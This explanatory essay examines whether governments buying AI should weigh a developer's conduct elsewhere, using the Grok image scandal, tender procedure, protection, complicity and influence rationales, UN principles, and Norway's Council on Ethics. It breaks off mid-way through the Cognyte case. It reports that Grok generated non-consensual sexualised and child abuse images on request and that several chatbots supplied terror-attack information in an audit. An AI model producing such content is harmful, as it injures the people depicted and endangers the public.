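# Conditioning Public AI Procurement on a Developer's Conduct Elsewhere

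## What it means to judge an AI supplier by its conduct elsewhere

Governments buy goods and services from companies through public procurement, under rules that aim to keep the competition open and the spending accountable. They now buy artificial intelligence this way, mostly chatbots and assistants that run on large language models, which are programs that learn from vast amounts of text how to answer questions and draft documents. The developer, the company that trains the model, usually has many other customers. It may run a consumer app, license the model to businesses and sell it to police forces, and no single customer sees all of its safety practices. The developer's conduct elsewhere is what it does outside the contract that a government is awarding.

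Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, is an example. In September 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the United States federal government, offered the models Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast to every federal agency at $0.42 per agency for 18 months, to March 2027 (GSA, 2025). The following winter, people on X, Musk's social network, found that Grok would undress the subjects of ordinary photographs on request. Branch (2026), in *The Trump Administration’s Grok Dilemma*, cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok made 3 million sexualised images in a few days, all without the subjects' consent. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. In Public Citizen's *Third Letter Sent to OMB Urging the Suspension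 and Removal of Grok*, thirty advocacy groups asked the White House budget office to suspend Grok in federal agencies, but the $0.42 offer still stood in February 2026.

A federal office that wants help drafting memos has no use for image editing, and its assistant may run with different settings from the one on X. In this case, the question is whether the images should count when that office chooses a supplier (the company that bids for or holds the contract).

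### How a public purchase runs

Most large public purchases go through a tender, a competition with published rules. The terms differ between countries, but the steps come in much the same order. The United Kingdom's Procurement Act 2023 is a convenient guide because it requires a public notice at nearly every step.

Procurement starts well before any bid. According to the UK government's training material, *Module 2*, organisations that spend £100 million or more a year must publish a pipeline notice covering planned purchases worth at least £2 million over the next 18 months. A buyer that wants to consult companies before settling its requirements announces that too. During these early talks, it can ask developers what they publish about safety and what they would be willing to disclose. Asking is easy at this stage because nobody has yet prepared a bid. The tender notice, which Welsh Government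 guidance lists as mandatory, then opens the competition.

Next the buyer checks whether each supplier may compete. Under European Union law, a buyer may award a contract only after verifying that the bid meets the published requirements, that no ground for exclusion applies to the bidder, and that the bidder has the necessary standing and ability. Exclusion keeps a supplier out of one tender, while debarment keeps it out of all covered public contracts for a set period. A central authority usually decides on debarment, so the individual buyer only has to consult a list. If conduct elsewhere counts at this stage, a bidder that fails the check is rejected regardless of its product's quality or price.

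Scoring is more forgiving. An award criterion is a published, weighted factor on which the buyer scores bids, such as price, accuracy in a trial or speed of support. A buyer could, for example, give 10 points out of 100 for the developer's safety testing. A bidder with no evidence of testing would lose those 10 points but could still win on the other 90. The buyer cannot add such a criterion once the bids are in. The UK training material *Module 7 assessment and award of contracts* tells buyers to describe the criteria in the tender notice or its accompanying documents. One form of UK tender lets a buyer refine them later, but the Act limits what it can refine and when.

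According to Procurement Pathway's *Procurement Act 2023*, the British civil service's guidance, at the award stage the buyer sends bidders an assessment summary that helps each of them understand why it won or lost, publishes a contract award notice, and then waits through a mandatory standstill period before signing. A buyer that marked a company down for its conduct elsewhere must therefore be ready to show the company its reasoning while the company still has time to object.

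An agency can also learn something about a developer's conduct elsewhere through the contract itself. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes a clause that the General Services Administration adopted in the autumn of 2026. A contractor must tell the government within seven calendar days about any material change that weakens the model's safeguards, increases bias or makes its answers less truthful. The government may run its own automated tests on the model, for safety among other things, and may suspend its use at any time. These terms concern the model that the agency uses, but a developer that loosened its safeguards for all customers at once would also have to report the change, even if the agency had not asked about its conduct elsewhere.

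Terms of this sort are still uncommon. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) reports on thousands of AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah, in which 77 per cent of provisions were boilerplate, 5.3 per cent dealt with transparency and 2.4 per cent with fairness and accountability. These are shares of provisions, so they don't show how many contracts had at least one useful clause, but they suggest that most buyers have not used the contract to learn much about the companies behind the systems.

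In the last stage, review, a losing bidder can take the decision to a court or a review body, and the buyer can reconsider the supplier when the contract comes up for renewal. Some of the state contracts run for a decade or more, so most of the conduct that might worry their buyers will happen after the award.

### Product, public record and conduct elsewhere

A buyer at any of these stages can be judging one of three things, and people arguing about AI procurement often switch between them.

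The plainest basis for judging an AI supplier is the product on offer. A buyer can test whether the assistant answers correctly, keeps data safe, and refuses dangerous requests. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Government Accountability Office, the auditor that works for the US Congress, found that all four chatbots produced information that could help someone carry out a terrorist attack. This is strong evidence about the products, but it gives a buyer little help in choosing between the companies because all four failed on the headline result.

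A buyer can also look at the supplier's record on public contracts, including whether it delivered on time, at the agreed price and to the agreed standard for earlier government customers. Buyers already do this routinely. Merve Hickok and Evanna Hu wrote in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology in 2024 that US governments mostly buy AI the way they buy ordinary software, with criteria that focus on cost and past performance (*Don't Let Governments Buy AI Systems That Ignore Human Rights*).

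Conduct elsewhere is everything a developer does apart from the product it is offering and its public contracts. Officials have the least guidance on this kind of conduct. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Buying AI* (2024), a study of 16 documents of guidance, law and policy that English local authorities rely on, found no clear or comprehensive account of how to buy AI in the public interest. The documents used more than 50 terms for some kind of benefit to society, sometimes interchangeably. A council officer who wanted to consider a developer's wider conduct would have to work out alone which of those terms covered it.

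### Safety practices, human rights record and other deployments

Conduct elsewhere needs dividing further, because the evidence for each part is of a different kind.

Safety practices are what a developer does to find and prevent harm, including the tests it runs, the staff it assigns and the risks it reports. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to assess the risks their services pose. X has published three annual reports under the Act, and Vergnolle found that none of them assessed Grok. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. Vergnolle also cites press reporting, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, although Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. A buyer can confirm that the reports omit Grok by reading them. The staffing figure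 is weaker evidence, and a buyer would have to ask xAI about it before relying on it.

A human rights record covers what a developer's systems have done to people's rights, whoever was using them. In 2022, police in Georgia arrested Randal Reid for a theft in Louisiana, a state he had never visited, and he spent a week in jail. A Louisiana sheriff's office had run surveillance footage through facial recognition software, made by Clearview AI according to Issues in Science and Technology, and the software had wrongly matched him. Although the customer was a public body, a buyer checking the company's past performance would ask the sheriff's office whether the company delivered, not ask Reid what happened to him. A later buyer would also have to decide how much responsibility for the arrest to assign to the developer, since the software made the false match and police officers acted on it.

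The category of other deployments covers the developer's products for other customers and any harm that results from them. Grok on X is the obvious example. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the British communications regulator's case page, shows how slowly firm evidence of such harm can emerge. Ofcom opened the case on 12 January 2026, after reports that people were using Grok on X to make intimate images without consent. By mid-October it had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and was still gathering evidence. If it finds reasonable grounds to think that the company broke the law, it must issue a provisional notice and hear the company's reply before it decides. A public buyer whose tender closed during the investigation would have had an allegation and many press reports, but no finding.

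### When one model serves every customer

These distinctions are hard to keep because developers seldom build a separate system for each buyer. A developer trains a model at great expense and then sells access to many buyers. *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026) reports that the General Services Administration agreed a deal for federal agencies to use OpenAI's ChatGPT models at half price, and that OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra among the tools public servants would get. Governments can buy from OpenAI directly, through resellers or on cloud marketplaces.

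So whether an incident on a consumer app is evidence about the government's version depends on where the fault lay. If the model learned in training to comply with a harmful request, every customer's copy is likely to share the tendency. If the fault lay in the filters and standing instructions that the developer added for one service, another customer's version may have different ones. Some faults don't involve the model. During its inquiry, Ofcom noticed that certain accounts on X could reach pornography without proving their age, and X closed the gap. That episode isn't evidence about how well Grok would summarise reports for a government office, though it may be evidence of how carefully the company runs its services.

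Outsiders often cannot tell which of these explanations is right. Vergnolle had to examine corporate law and the technical links between X and Grok to establish that Grok comes in three variants and that X should have covered it in its risk reports. A procurement officer faces a similar problem with less time, and mostly relies on the developer to explain what the government and consumer versions share. If they share a model, a question about the consumer version is partly a question about the product being bought, and the buyer can ask it on that basis.

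### A health agency and three bidders

A hypothetical example helps to distinguish these points. A national health agency will spend 10 million euros a year for four years on an AI assistant, and three companies bid.

Bidder A, a developer, has published reports of two serious incidents. Bidder B, also a developer, has published nothing, and a regulator is investigating another of its products. Bidder C is a local integrator, a company that fits other firms' technology into a customer's systems, and is offering A's model under a resale agreement.

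A's record looks the worst, mainly because A documented it. B's silence could mean that nothing has gone wrong, that B did not check, or that B checked and withheld the results. The agency cannot tell which from the bid. The investigation adds some reason for concern, but like Ofcom's inquiry into X, it may continue past the award date.

C raises a different problem, because the supplier and the developer are separate companies. The American clause only partly addresses this. As Will reports, the main contractor must use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors, but the clause's obligations pass down only to subcontractors that handle government data. An Nvidia executive argued for that approach during the consultation: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." Under such a rule, A would have no direct obligations to the health agency if C ran the model on its own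 servers and no patient records reached A.

Suppose the agency decides to exclude any company that has had a serious incident. If it applies the rule only to the company that signs the bid, it excludes A but not C, and may end up buying A's model through C anyway, perhaps at a mark-up. If it applies the rule to the model's developer as well, it excludes both A and C, leaving only B, the bidder it knows least about.

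## Deciding why conduct elsewhere should count

The health agency ran into difficulty because it chose a rule before deciding what the rule was for. It might want to keep patients safe (protection), avoid paying wrongdoers (complicity), or push developers to take more care (influence). Each reason makes different conduct relevant and supports different responses.

### Protection

A public buyer has to answer for what happens under its own contract: whether the assistant works, whether patients' records leak, and whether the money is well spent. If a developer's behaviour towards other customers makes one of those failures more likely, and the buyer can't learn as much by testing the product or solve the problem with a contract term, it should take that behaviour into account, much as a homeowner asks a builder for references. Doing so doesn't require a moral judgement of the company.

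The hard part is showing that a developer's conduct elsewhere predicts how it will treat the agency. Conduct is useful evidence against a bidder only if it is more common among developers that would fail the agency than among those that would not. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10 of every 100 developers would hide a serious fault from the agency. Six of those 10 have already hidden a fault from another customer, and so have 9 of the other 90. Of the 15 developers that have hidden a fault before, 6 would hide one from the agency, so learning that a bidder has done so raises the risk from 10 to 40 per cent. Some conduct that looks bad may be more common among the candid developers. If 45 of the 90 candid developers have published a report of a serious incident, but only 2 of the 10 secretive ones have, a published report lowers the risk to about 4 per cent.

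If the aim is protection, only a fairly narrow range of conduct is relevant. It includes faults in a model that the government's version shares, weak security, and dishonesty towards customers or regulators. In *Horizontal Policies in Public Procurement*, which classifies the social and environmental aims that governments pursue when they buy, Arrowsmith (2010) notes that a supplier's past failure to meet requirements may be evidence that it can't meet the next ones. But a developer's sale of surveillance tools to a foreign police force would give the agency very little evidence about whether an assistant will summarise patient notes correctly. Someone could reply that a company willing to make such a sale can't be trusted with anything, but that is a factual claim about how companies behave, and the buyer would need evidence for it.

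Since the aim is to lower a risk, the buyer should choose the mildest measure that lowers it enough, such as extra tests, a duty to report incidents or a right to suspend the service. Exclusion makes sense when none of these would work. If the developer retrains the model and shows that the fault is gone, the buyer no longer has a protective reason to exclude the developer, however much harm the fault did. British exclusion rules are consistent with this aim because they don't treat exclusion as a punishment or a deterrent.

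### Complicity

Someone who knows that a shop sells stolen goods has a reason to go elsewhere, even if the shop never notices the lost sale. According to the complicity argument, the state has a similar reason to refuse some developers. If a developer is doing serious wrong, and buying from it would contribute to that wrong or give the state a share of the gains, the state shouldn't buy without a very strong justification. This holds even if the refusal achieves nothing, for example because the developer sells the same licences to another customer the next day.

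A government that buys from a wrongdoer may help fund the wrong or may benefit from it, and these are separate objections. Federal agencies pay $0.42 each for Grok, which adds almost nothing to xAI's income, so it is hard to argue that they fund any wrong, though they do lend the company their name. But a government can benefit from wrongdoing through a low price, if a developer undercuts its rivals by skipping legally required tests or exploiting the workers who label its training data. Arrowsmith gives older examples of both concerns. New York excluded some firms so that government contracts would not raise revenue for criminal activity, and South Africa's procurement reforms dealt with companies that gained an unfair advantage by evading tax or labour law.

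Arrowsmith writes that governments also exclude lawbreakers to set an example and avoid public criticism. Avoiding criticism is a weaker reason than avoiding complicity, because even a grave wrong draws no criticism if the press doesn't report it.

A buyer that relies on complicity has to establish that the developer was responsible for a serious wrong. A careful developer whose model fails in a way that nobody could foresee hasn't done wrong, even though the failure may matter a great deal for protection. The developer's share of the blame for Randal Reid's wrongful arrest is open to argument. The Grok images are a clearer case, since the company's own service produced them, although its users asked for them. The conduct doesn't need to be connected with the product. Surveillance sales to an abusive police force could be decisive on grounds of complicity even when the buyer wants a medical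 assistant, although they are weak evidence about that product.

The natural remedy is to refuse to buy. Arrowsmith thinks it unlikely that a government would let companies with corruption convictions compete and give extra points to those without. Taking ten points off a bid because of child sexual abuse images would be just as odd, since a low enough price could make up the lost points. Refusal can still have exceptions. European Union law requires buyers to exclude companies convicted of certain crimes but allows exceptions in the public interest. A hospital with no other source of an essential system might have a good case for one.

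A state's complicity in a developer's wrongdoing generally ends when the developer stops and makes amends to the victims. It can last longer if the wrongdoing helped produce the product. A state that buys a model trained on unlawfully obtained medical records still benefits from those records after the developer has apologised.

### Influence

A government may also want to change what developers do. The European law professor Tribus (2021) makes the broadest version of this argument: because the state uses procurement to change society, a supplier's improved behaviour should extend to all its business and set an example for companies that never sell to government. This argument can apply even if the developer poses no danger to the buyer and has done nothing wrong. It requires only that the developer could behave better, that it values the contract or the reputation that comes with it enough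 to change, and that the change is worth what the buyer gives up to get it.

In Issues in Science and Technology, Hickok and Hu describe how this might work for AI in the United States. State and local agencies often buy AI with federal grants that carry federal procurement conditions, and refer to federal guidelines when they spend their own money. Most of their vendors also have federal contracts. One set of federal requirements could therefore affect products that the federal government never buys. The argument is plausible for widely sold products, but the federal government pays xAI so little that it has almost no money to withhold. It would have to rely on how much xAI values federal users, an official endorsement or later contracts.

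Governments have long tried to use contracts to achieve social goals, a practice McCrudden (2004) calls "linkage" in *Using public procurement to achieve social outcomes*. McCrudden finds that it was already popular in nineteenth-century Europe and North America as a way to address labour standards and unemployment. In the twentieth century governments also used contracts to provide jobs for disabled workers, and during and after the Second World War the United States used them to promote racial equality. McCrudden's other examples include Malaysia, South Africa and Canada, and more recent attempts by buyers to promote human rights across borders. In *Buying Social Justice*, a book on the same practice, McCrudden defends it as legitimate against economists who call it inefficient and lawyers who object on grounds of free competition and international economic law.

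This history shows that linkage is an established use of public money, and there is some evidence that it works. According to Buildings and Cities, programmes in Northern Ireland and the United States increased employment in the groups they aimed to help. But most of this record concerns whom contractors hired and what they paid, which an inspector can check in a payroll. It is much harder to check how carefully a developer tests a model, and a company can produce documents that look careful without changing its practice.

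If the purpose is to influence developers, any conduct the government would like to change is relevant, including lawful conduct. The best remedies leave the developer a way to qualify, so extra points or a contract condition will often work better than exclusion. The buyer has to announce the condition early enough for developers to act on it, and readmit those that improve, because a permanent ban removes the incentive to improve. If developers don't respond at all, the condition loses this justification, though their failure to respond wouldn't undermine a condition meant to avoid complicity.

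### What the UN principles ask of a state that buys

The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011, are the main international standard on what states should expect of companies. Two of the principles apply directly to public purchasing.

Principle 5 applies when a state contracts with a company for services that may affect people's human rights. The state keeps its obligations after it hands over the work, so it should adequately oversee the company. According to the commentary, the contract should make clear that the company must respect human rights, and the state should provide for independent monitoring. The principle is close to the protection argument because it concerns the service the company will deliver. It would justify asking how an AI system that screens benefit claims has treated claimants elsewhere.

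Under Principle 6, states should use their influence to promote respect for human rights by the companies they do business with. According to the commentary, procurement gives states "unique opportunities" to do this, including through contract terms. The principle covers ordinary purchases as well as public services, and it doesn't limit a company's respect for human rights to the contract. But "promote" is a mild word, and a state could arguably satisfy it with a paragraph in its standard terms. The commentary also calls for due regard to states' other national and international obligations, so the principle doesn't override procurement law.

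The document comes closest to addressing complicity in its provisions on dealings other than procurement. The commentary to Principle 4 warns export credit agencies and similar bodies that they put themselves at risk, including legally, if they ignore harm done by the companies they support. Principle 7, on areas of armed conflict, says that states should deny public support and services to a company that is involved in gross human rights abuses and refuses to cooperate in addressing them. A government could apply this test to AI purchases, and requiring a refusal to cooperate would be a useful safeguard, but this would go beyond the text. The document also says that it creates no new obligations in international law, and that states are not automatically responsible for abuses by private companies.

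The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025) applies the principles to AI. The group received written submissions from more than 75 states, companies, civil society organisations and academics. The report recommends that states prohibit deploying AI systems that can't comply with human rights standards, and calls for international red lines against uses such as mass surveillance, predictive policing and social scoring. It also urges states to "use procurement and deployment to drive compliance with human rights standards" and to require human rights due diligence, in which an organisation identifies, prevents and accounts for its effects on people's rights.

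The report makes 15 recommendations to states, and none is to exclude a developer for what it does for other customers. Due diligence throughout a system's life would still cover some of that conduct, such as the exploitation of workers in the AI supply chain, which the group says buyers have largely neglected. The report is also limited as a guide to buying chatbots, because it deals mainly with systems built for specific tasks and does not directly cover how companies develop AI, which includes many of a developer's safety practices.

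### Who should make the rules

A government that wants developers to behave better can usually propose a law. When it uses contracts instead, officials set rules for only some companies, often without a vote and with weaker safeguards. *Linking International Markets and Global Justice*, a review of McCrudden's book in the Michigan Law Review, asks whether a state should be able to pursue social aims as a buyer in ways that would be unlawful for it as a regulator.

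Courts and legislatures have sometimes limited how far public buyers can consider a company's conduct elsewhere. Arrowsmith recounts how British councils in the 1980s excluded firms that had dealings with South Africa under apartheid, although the councils had no power to regulate such matters directly. A court case between Shell and Lewisham council, and then the Local Government Act 1988, ended this practice. Some US states excluded contractors with connections to Myanmar, but that policy was found unconstitutional. In the European Union, the legislature has restricted how far buyers may reward companies for being socially responsible. *The contribution of EU public procurement law to corporate social responsibility* interprets these limits as putting companies' right to compete ahead of public authorities' freedom to choose a supplier on public interest grounds.

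The objection is strongest when the conduct is legal. The UN Working Group points out that the EU's AI Act lets companies export systems that it bans within the EU, and calls this a double standard. A European city that excluded a developer for such exports might be acting on a sound moral view, but it would also be imposing a rule that the EU's legislators chose not to make.

The best reply is that a legislature can authorise linkage, and some have. Northern Ireland's fair employment law applies to public and private employers generally, and public contracts help enforce it because disqualification from them is one sanction for breaking it. Arrowsmith argues that the constitutional worries are reasons to use procurement carefully, with published criteria and fair procedures, but don't make it unsuitable as a policy tool.

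Hickok and Hu go further and urge the US government to use procurement rules while there is no broader AI legislation. That would be quick, but the legislature may have chosen not to act, and any administration could use the same power. One could require stronger safeguards, and the next could make developers remove them. A buyer that wants to influence developers should therefore act under a published policy, preferably one set out in a statute. A buyer that only wants to protect itself needs much less authority, because judging whether a supplier will perform is already part of its job. A buyer that wants to avoid complicity can rely on a court's finding that the developer broke the law, since others set and applied that standard. If the conduct was lawful, the buyer needs the same authority as it would to influence developers.

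### Whether buyers can judge developers

A buyer with the authority to set such conditions may still lack the skill to do so. Albert Sanchez-Graells, a law professor at the University of Bristol, developed this criticism in his article *Responsibly Buying Artificial Intelligence*. British policy expects public buyers to turn general principles such as fairness, safety and accountability into contract terms that AI suppliers must follow, which Sanchez-Graells calls regulation by contract. Orla Lynskey's review of the article in Jotwell explains the two assumptions that he thinks are wrong.

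Using procurement to govern AI assumes that the procurement team can control both the company and the government department that will use the system, but the team works for the department. If a welfare department wants a tool, its own buyers are badly placed to stop it, and once the contract starts, the department and the company can decide between themselves how to use the tool. Governing AI this way also assumes that the public side makes the rules and the company follows them. Without detailed guidance, though, buyers fall back on industry standards, and the company decides what those standards require of its own system.

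The European Union's model contract clauses for AI illustrate the second problem. Sanchez-Graells (2025) points out in *UN WG on business and human rights' report on AI procurement* that the clause on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity leaves all the substance to annexes, one of which is blank and another nearly blank. He also cites the British National Audit Office, which found that government has too few people with digital commercial skills. The UN Working Group found that buyers have little time to question what AI companies tell them.

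Sanchez-Graells writes about systems that the state itself uses, and his criticism applies with more force to conduct elsewhere. A buyer can test the product, but it has no right to inspect the developer's work for other customers, and the department waiting for the tool will not be eager to hear about that work. Buyers can avoid some of these problems if another body investigates for them. Northern Ireland's Equality Commission has to tell buyers which firms have broken the fair employment law. In the United States, when Arrowsmith wrote, an office in the Department of Labor decided whether contractors were meeting their equality obligations. She thinks that such bodies make decisions more consistent, give companies better safeguards and avoid delaying individual purchases.

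Sanchez-Graells proposes a similar solution. His policy briefing, *Guaranteeing public sector adoption of trustworthy AI*, calls for mandatory requirements in place of industry-led standards, and his article proposes an independent authority to certify technology for public use. Such an authority could also keep a record of findings about developers. It would have to decide whether to act before a court or regulator has reached a finding. The World Bank's rules allow it to exclude a company for corruption without a criminal conviction. Arrowsmith sees no objection to this in principle, because losing a contract is a lesser consequence than a conviction.

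### Fewer bidders and selective morality

Excluding companies reduces competition, and the remaining bidders may pass on the cost of complying. Conditions that cover a company's whole business tend to be more expensive than conditions on one contract. The problem is worse for AI because, as the UN Working Group notes, only a few large companies design and develop it. Hickok and Hu reply that it is hard to imagine successful businesses leaving a market as big as the US government's. That may be right, but the argument does not extend to a small country or a city council, which buys far less.

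How much the cost of excluding a bidder matters depends on the reason for excluding it. Suppose exclusion adds 5 per cent, or 2 million euros, to the health agency's 40-million-euro contract. If the aim is protection, the agency can compare that sum with the harm avoided. Exclusion would break even if it cut the chance of a data breach costing 50 million euros by 4 percentage points. If the aim is influence, the extra spending is justified only if it really changes the developer's behaviour. If the aim is to avoid complicity in a wrong, the agency has to ask whether spending the money this way would deprive patients of something more important. The agency may not know the extra cost, since it never sees what an excluded company would have bid. An award criterion, as Arrowsmith explains, lets a buyer compare the bids and see what its preference costs.

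Another objection is that governments may be selective, excluding one developer for conduct that they tolerate in another or engage in themselves. Hickok and Hu describe how Dutch tax authorities, relying largely on an algorithm, wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. A government with that record is in an awkward position if it refuses to deal with a company over a discriminatory system.

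Inconsistency doesn't make a justified exclusion wrong, and it can be a good reason to apply the rule more widely. But it is unfair to the excluded company if a competitor has done the same thing, and it can hide favouritism. Arrowsmith warns that officials may abuse exclusions to protect a preferred supplier. A government that excludes developers for protection or to avoid complicity should treat equal risks and equal wrongs alike. Consistency is harder when the aim is influence, because a government that wants results has good reason to put pressure only on the developers most likely to give way. That may work, but it looks arbitrary to the companies concerned, which is another reason to make influence a matter of general policy.

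### How the reason settles later choices

A buyer can have more than one of these reasons, but it should write down which one its decision rests on. Otherwise it may defend an exclusion as protection and then refuse to lift it after the developer has fixed the fault, and a court could reasonably suspect another motive. The reason also determines much of the condition's design.

| Choice | Protection | Complicity | Influence |
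|---|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | Whoever built the system or will run it | Whoever did the wrong and gains from the sale | Whoever can change the conduct |
| What the buyer must show | A higher risk to this contract | A serious wrong and responsibility for it | Conduct that can change and that the buyer can check |
| Usual remedy | Tests and reporting duties, with exclusion as a last resort | Refusal to buy | Points or conditions that developers know in advance |
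| When it ends | When the risk has gone | When the wrong has stopped and the developer has made amends | When the developer complies or the pressure has clearly failed |

If the health agency's aim is protection, it should ask what caused A's two incidents and ask B for the kind of evidence that A has already published. C is offering A's model, so any fault in the model also counts against C, but a fault in the way A runs its own service might not. If the aim is to avoid complicity, A's incidents matter only if they involved serious wrongdoing. In that case, the agency should treat A's and C's bids alike, because buying through C would still send money to A. The investigation of B would not yet be enough to justify refusing its bid.

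If the agency wants influence, excluding A would be a mistake, because other developers would learn that they can lose a contract by publishing an incident and that B's silence was safer. The agency would do better to give points for disclosure and to ask C what it can get A to agree to.

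## Setting criteria and a threshold, with lessons from ethical investment funds

Whichever reason the health agency chooses, it needs a rule that bidders can read before they bid. The rule has to list the conduct that counts and set a threshold for how bad that conduct must be. Public buyers have little practice writing such rules for AI, but some investors have used similar rules for twenty years. Norway built an unusually open system for ethical exclusions, which are an investment fund's decisions not to hold a company's securities because of its products or conduct.

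The Government Pension Fund Global, often called the Oil Fund, invests Norway's oil wealth abroad and is worth more than 22,000 billion kroner. In *Mer butikk, mindre etikk?*, an analysis for the broadcaster NRK, Tollersrud (2026) calls the fund's Council on Ethics a kind of gold standard that many countries have copied. The Ministry of Finance wrote the fund's ethical guidelines, the five-member Council investigated companies and recommended what to do, and the central bank, Norges Bank, which manages the fund, made the decisions. The ministry repealed those guidelines on 7 November 2025 after a dispute about their scope.

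### Product criteria and conduct criteria

The repealed guidelines, reprinted in the Council on Ethics' *Annual Report 2025* (2026), included product criteria, which covered what a company makes. The fund could not invest in producers of tobacco, recreational cannabis, or weapons that violate humanitarian principles in normal use, such as nuclear weapons and cluster munitions. The bank could also exclude mining and power companies above fixed limits for coal, for instance if coal brought in 30 per cent or more of their income. These criteria left little room for argument, but someone still had to decide exactly what they covered. A nuclear weapon has hundreds of purpose-built components, and in 2017 the Council hired an expert to advise on which of them should count (*The Council's activities, 2015–2025*).

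The conduct criteria covered what a company does or helps others to do: serious or systematic human rights violations, serious violations of people's rights in war, certain arms sales, severe environmental damage, unacceptable greenhouse gas emissions, and gross corruption or other serious financial crime. A final criterion covered other particularly serious violations of fundamental ethical norms. Exclusion for conduct was optional, because the fund preferred to influence companies as a shareholder and because nobody could check the behaviour of every company it invested in.

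The Council on Ethics' *Observation and exclusion of companies* lists the companies excluded from the fund as of the end of 2025. The bank had excluded 76 companies for their conduct and 39 for their products on the Council's advice, and another 65 over coal on its own initiative. The 76 included 27 for environmental damage alone, 21 for their part in war or conflict, and 10 for human rights abuses alone. The fund held about 7,200 companies, so the bank had excluded roughly one company for conduct for every 95 in the fund.

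None of the criteria mentions AI. They describe harms rather than technologies, so the Council could apply them to surveillance software and to violence that followed online hate speech. A public buyer that wrote its criteria around particular AI techniques would have to revise them much more often.

### How the Council investigated a company

Cases usually began with news reports about companies in the fund, which two monitoring services searched for. Other cases came from tips by organisations and individuals, or from the Council's own reviews of risky industries. The Council prioritised cases by how serious and widespread the harm was, how closely the company was connected with it, and how likely the harm was to continue. In 2025 it worked on cases about 363 companies, with nine staff and a budget of 20.3 million kroner. It opened 261 of its cases that year and closed 174 of those without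 passing anything to the bank.

Campaign groups and the UN human rights office publish lists of companies with links to Israeli settlements in the West Bank. The Council on Ethics found these lists useful but did not simply adopt them. Its *Work under the various criteria* explains that many lists include any company that has ever had a link, while the guidelines required a close, ongoing connection. In some cases the Council could not confirm that the company did the business described. A buyer that copied a campaign group's ranking of AI developers would likewise risk applying somebody else's criteria.

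Early on, the Council wrote to each company with questions and explained which circumstances might lead to exclusion. Before recommending exclusion or observation for conduct, it also sent the company a draft for comment. If a company didn't answer, the Council could count its silence as adding to the risk. The Council didn't take good policies as proof of good practice. Its investigators had often found decent guidelines at head office and poor conditions in the factory, so it asked for risk assessments, whistleblowing reports and action plans.

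The method depended on someone having reported the problem, a weakness that would matter for AI too. More than half of the fund's companies were Asian, but Asian companies made up only 29 per cent of those the Council assessed in 2025. North American companies were 20 per cent of the holdings and 28 per cent of those assessed. The war in Gaza explains part of the difference, but the Council also reports that news monitoring is weaker in emerging markets. For a similar reason, bidder A, which publishes its incidents, would attract more scrutiny than bidder B.

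### The test of unacceptable risk

The Council asked whether there was an unacceptable risk that a company would commit or contribute to serious wrongs in the future, not whether it deserved punishment. It treated past conduct as evidence of that risk.

The Council relied on the Mestad Committee, which reviewed the guidelines in 2020, to decide when a risk was unacceptable. The committee wanted a high threshold based on how serious the wrong was and how closely the company was involved. A company was closely involved if its acts or omissions caused, facilitated or encouraged a business partner's wrongdoing. A looser connection could be enough if the wrong was particularly serious and foreseeable. "Contribution" had its everyday meaning and did not require criminal complicity. But an earlier committee had said in 2004 that holding shares did not make the fund a contributor to acts that nobody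 could reasonably have foreseen, or to matters over which the company had little control.

Under a forward-looking test, a company with a bad record can avoid exclusion, as the case of Toronto-Dominion, a Canadian bank, shows. In 2024 the American authorities fined it $3 billion for failures in its controls against money laundering, and its American subsidiary pleaded guilty to offences over ten years. The Council saw signs of a pattern and of cultural problems. It still recommended observation instead of exclusion, because the fines and the authorities' demands gave the company a reason to improve, and it had replaced staff and announced new safeguards. A rule that automatically excluded any company with a criminal conviction would have excluded the bank.

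### The bank's decision and the route back

Norges Bank was free to reject the Council's advice. It could consider how likely further violations were, how severe they were, what the company was doing to prevent them, and whether it was helping the people it had harmed. It also had to consider whether it could reduce the risk through engagement, which means using its rights as a shareholder, such as voting and talking to management.

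Between 2015 and 2025 the bank excluded 88 companies on the Council's recommendation, put 23 under observation and chose engagement for 10. The bank used observation when it was uncertain whether there were grounds for exclusion or what the company would do in future. Observation normally lasted four years, during which the Council monitored the company and reported to the bank. The Council had wanted seven of the 23 companies excluded.

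When the bank announced a decision, the Council published its full recommendation, and if the bank had chosen a different measure, it had to explain why. In 2025 the bank declined to exclude the mining companies Rio Tinto and South32 and engaged with them instead. Outsiders could compare the Council's case for exclusion with what the bank did.

Exclusions had no fixed term. The Council reviewed the excluded companies every year and recommended readmission when the grounds for exclusion no longer applied. Excluded companies received an explanation of this process and could ask for a new assessment, as six did in 2025. The bank revoked 20 exclusions between 2015 and 2025. Lifting exclusions once their grounds no longer apply fits the complicity reason for refusing to deal with a company, since the fund's stated purpose was to avoid owning companies that cause or contribute to serious wrongs.

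### Cognyte

On 17 June 2022 the Council on Ethics recommended that the fund exclude Cognyte, an Israeli company that sells surveillance software, mostly to governments. The fund owned 0.87 per cent of Cognyte's shares, worth 79 million kroner. The Council's *Recommendation to exclude Cognyte Software Ltd from investment* (2022) is a good model for reasoning about a technology company whose customers do the harm.

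Many of the allegations concerned Verint, the company from which Cognyte split off in 2021. Amnesty International had reported that Verint supplied interception equipment to South Sudan, whose security services were accused of torture and murder. Documents it had seen showed that a telecoms company paid Verint at least $762,236 between 2015 and 2017 at the authorities' behest. The Israeli newspaper *Haaretz* had reported sales to Azerbaijan, where a man who trained on the products recalled a question about how to find out people's "sexual inclinations" through Facebook. Other reports concerned activists and religious minorities in Indonesia and government critics in Bahrain. In December 2021 Facebook's owner, Meta, reported that Cognyte had used fake profiles on Meta's platforms to collect data, that its customers were in nine countries, and that the targets included journalists and politicians.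 Meta deleted about 100 accounts.

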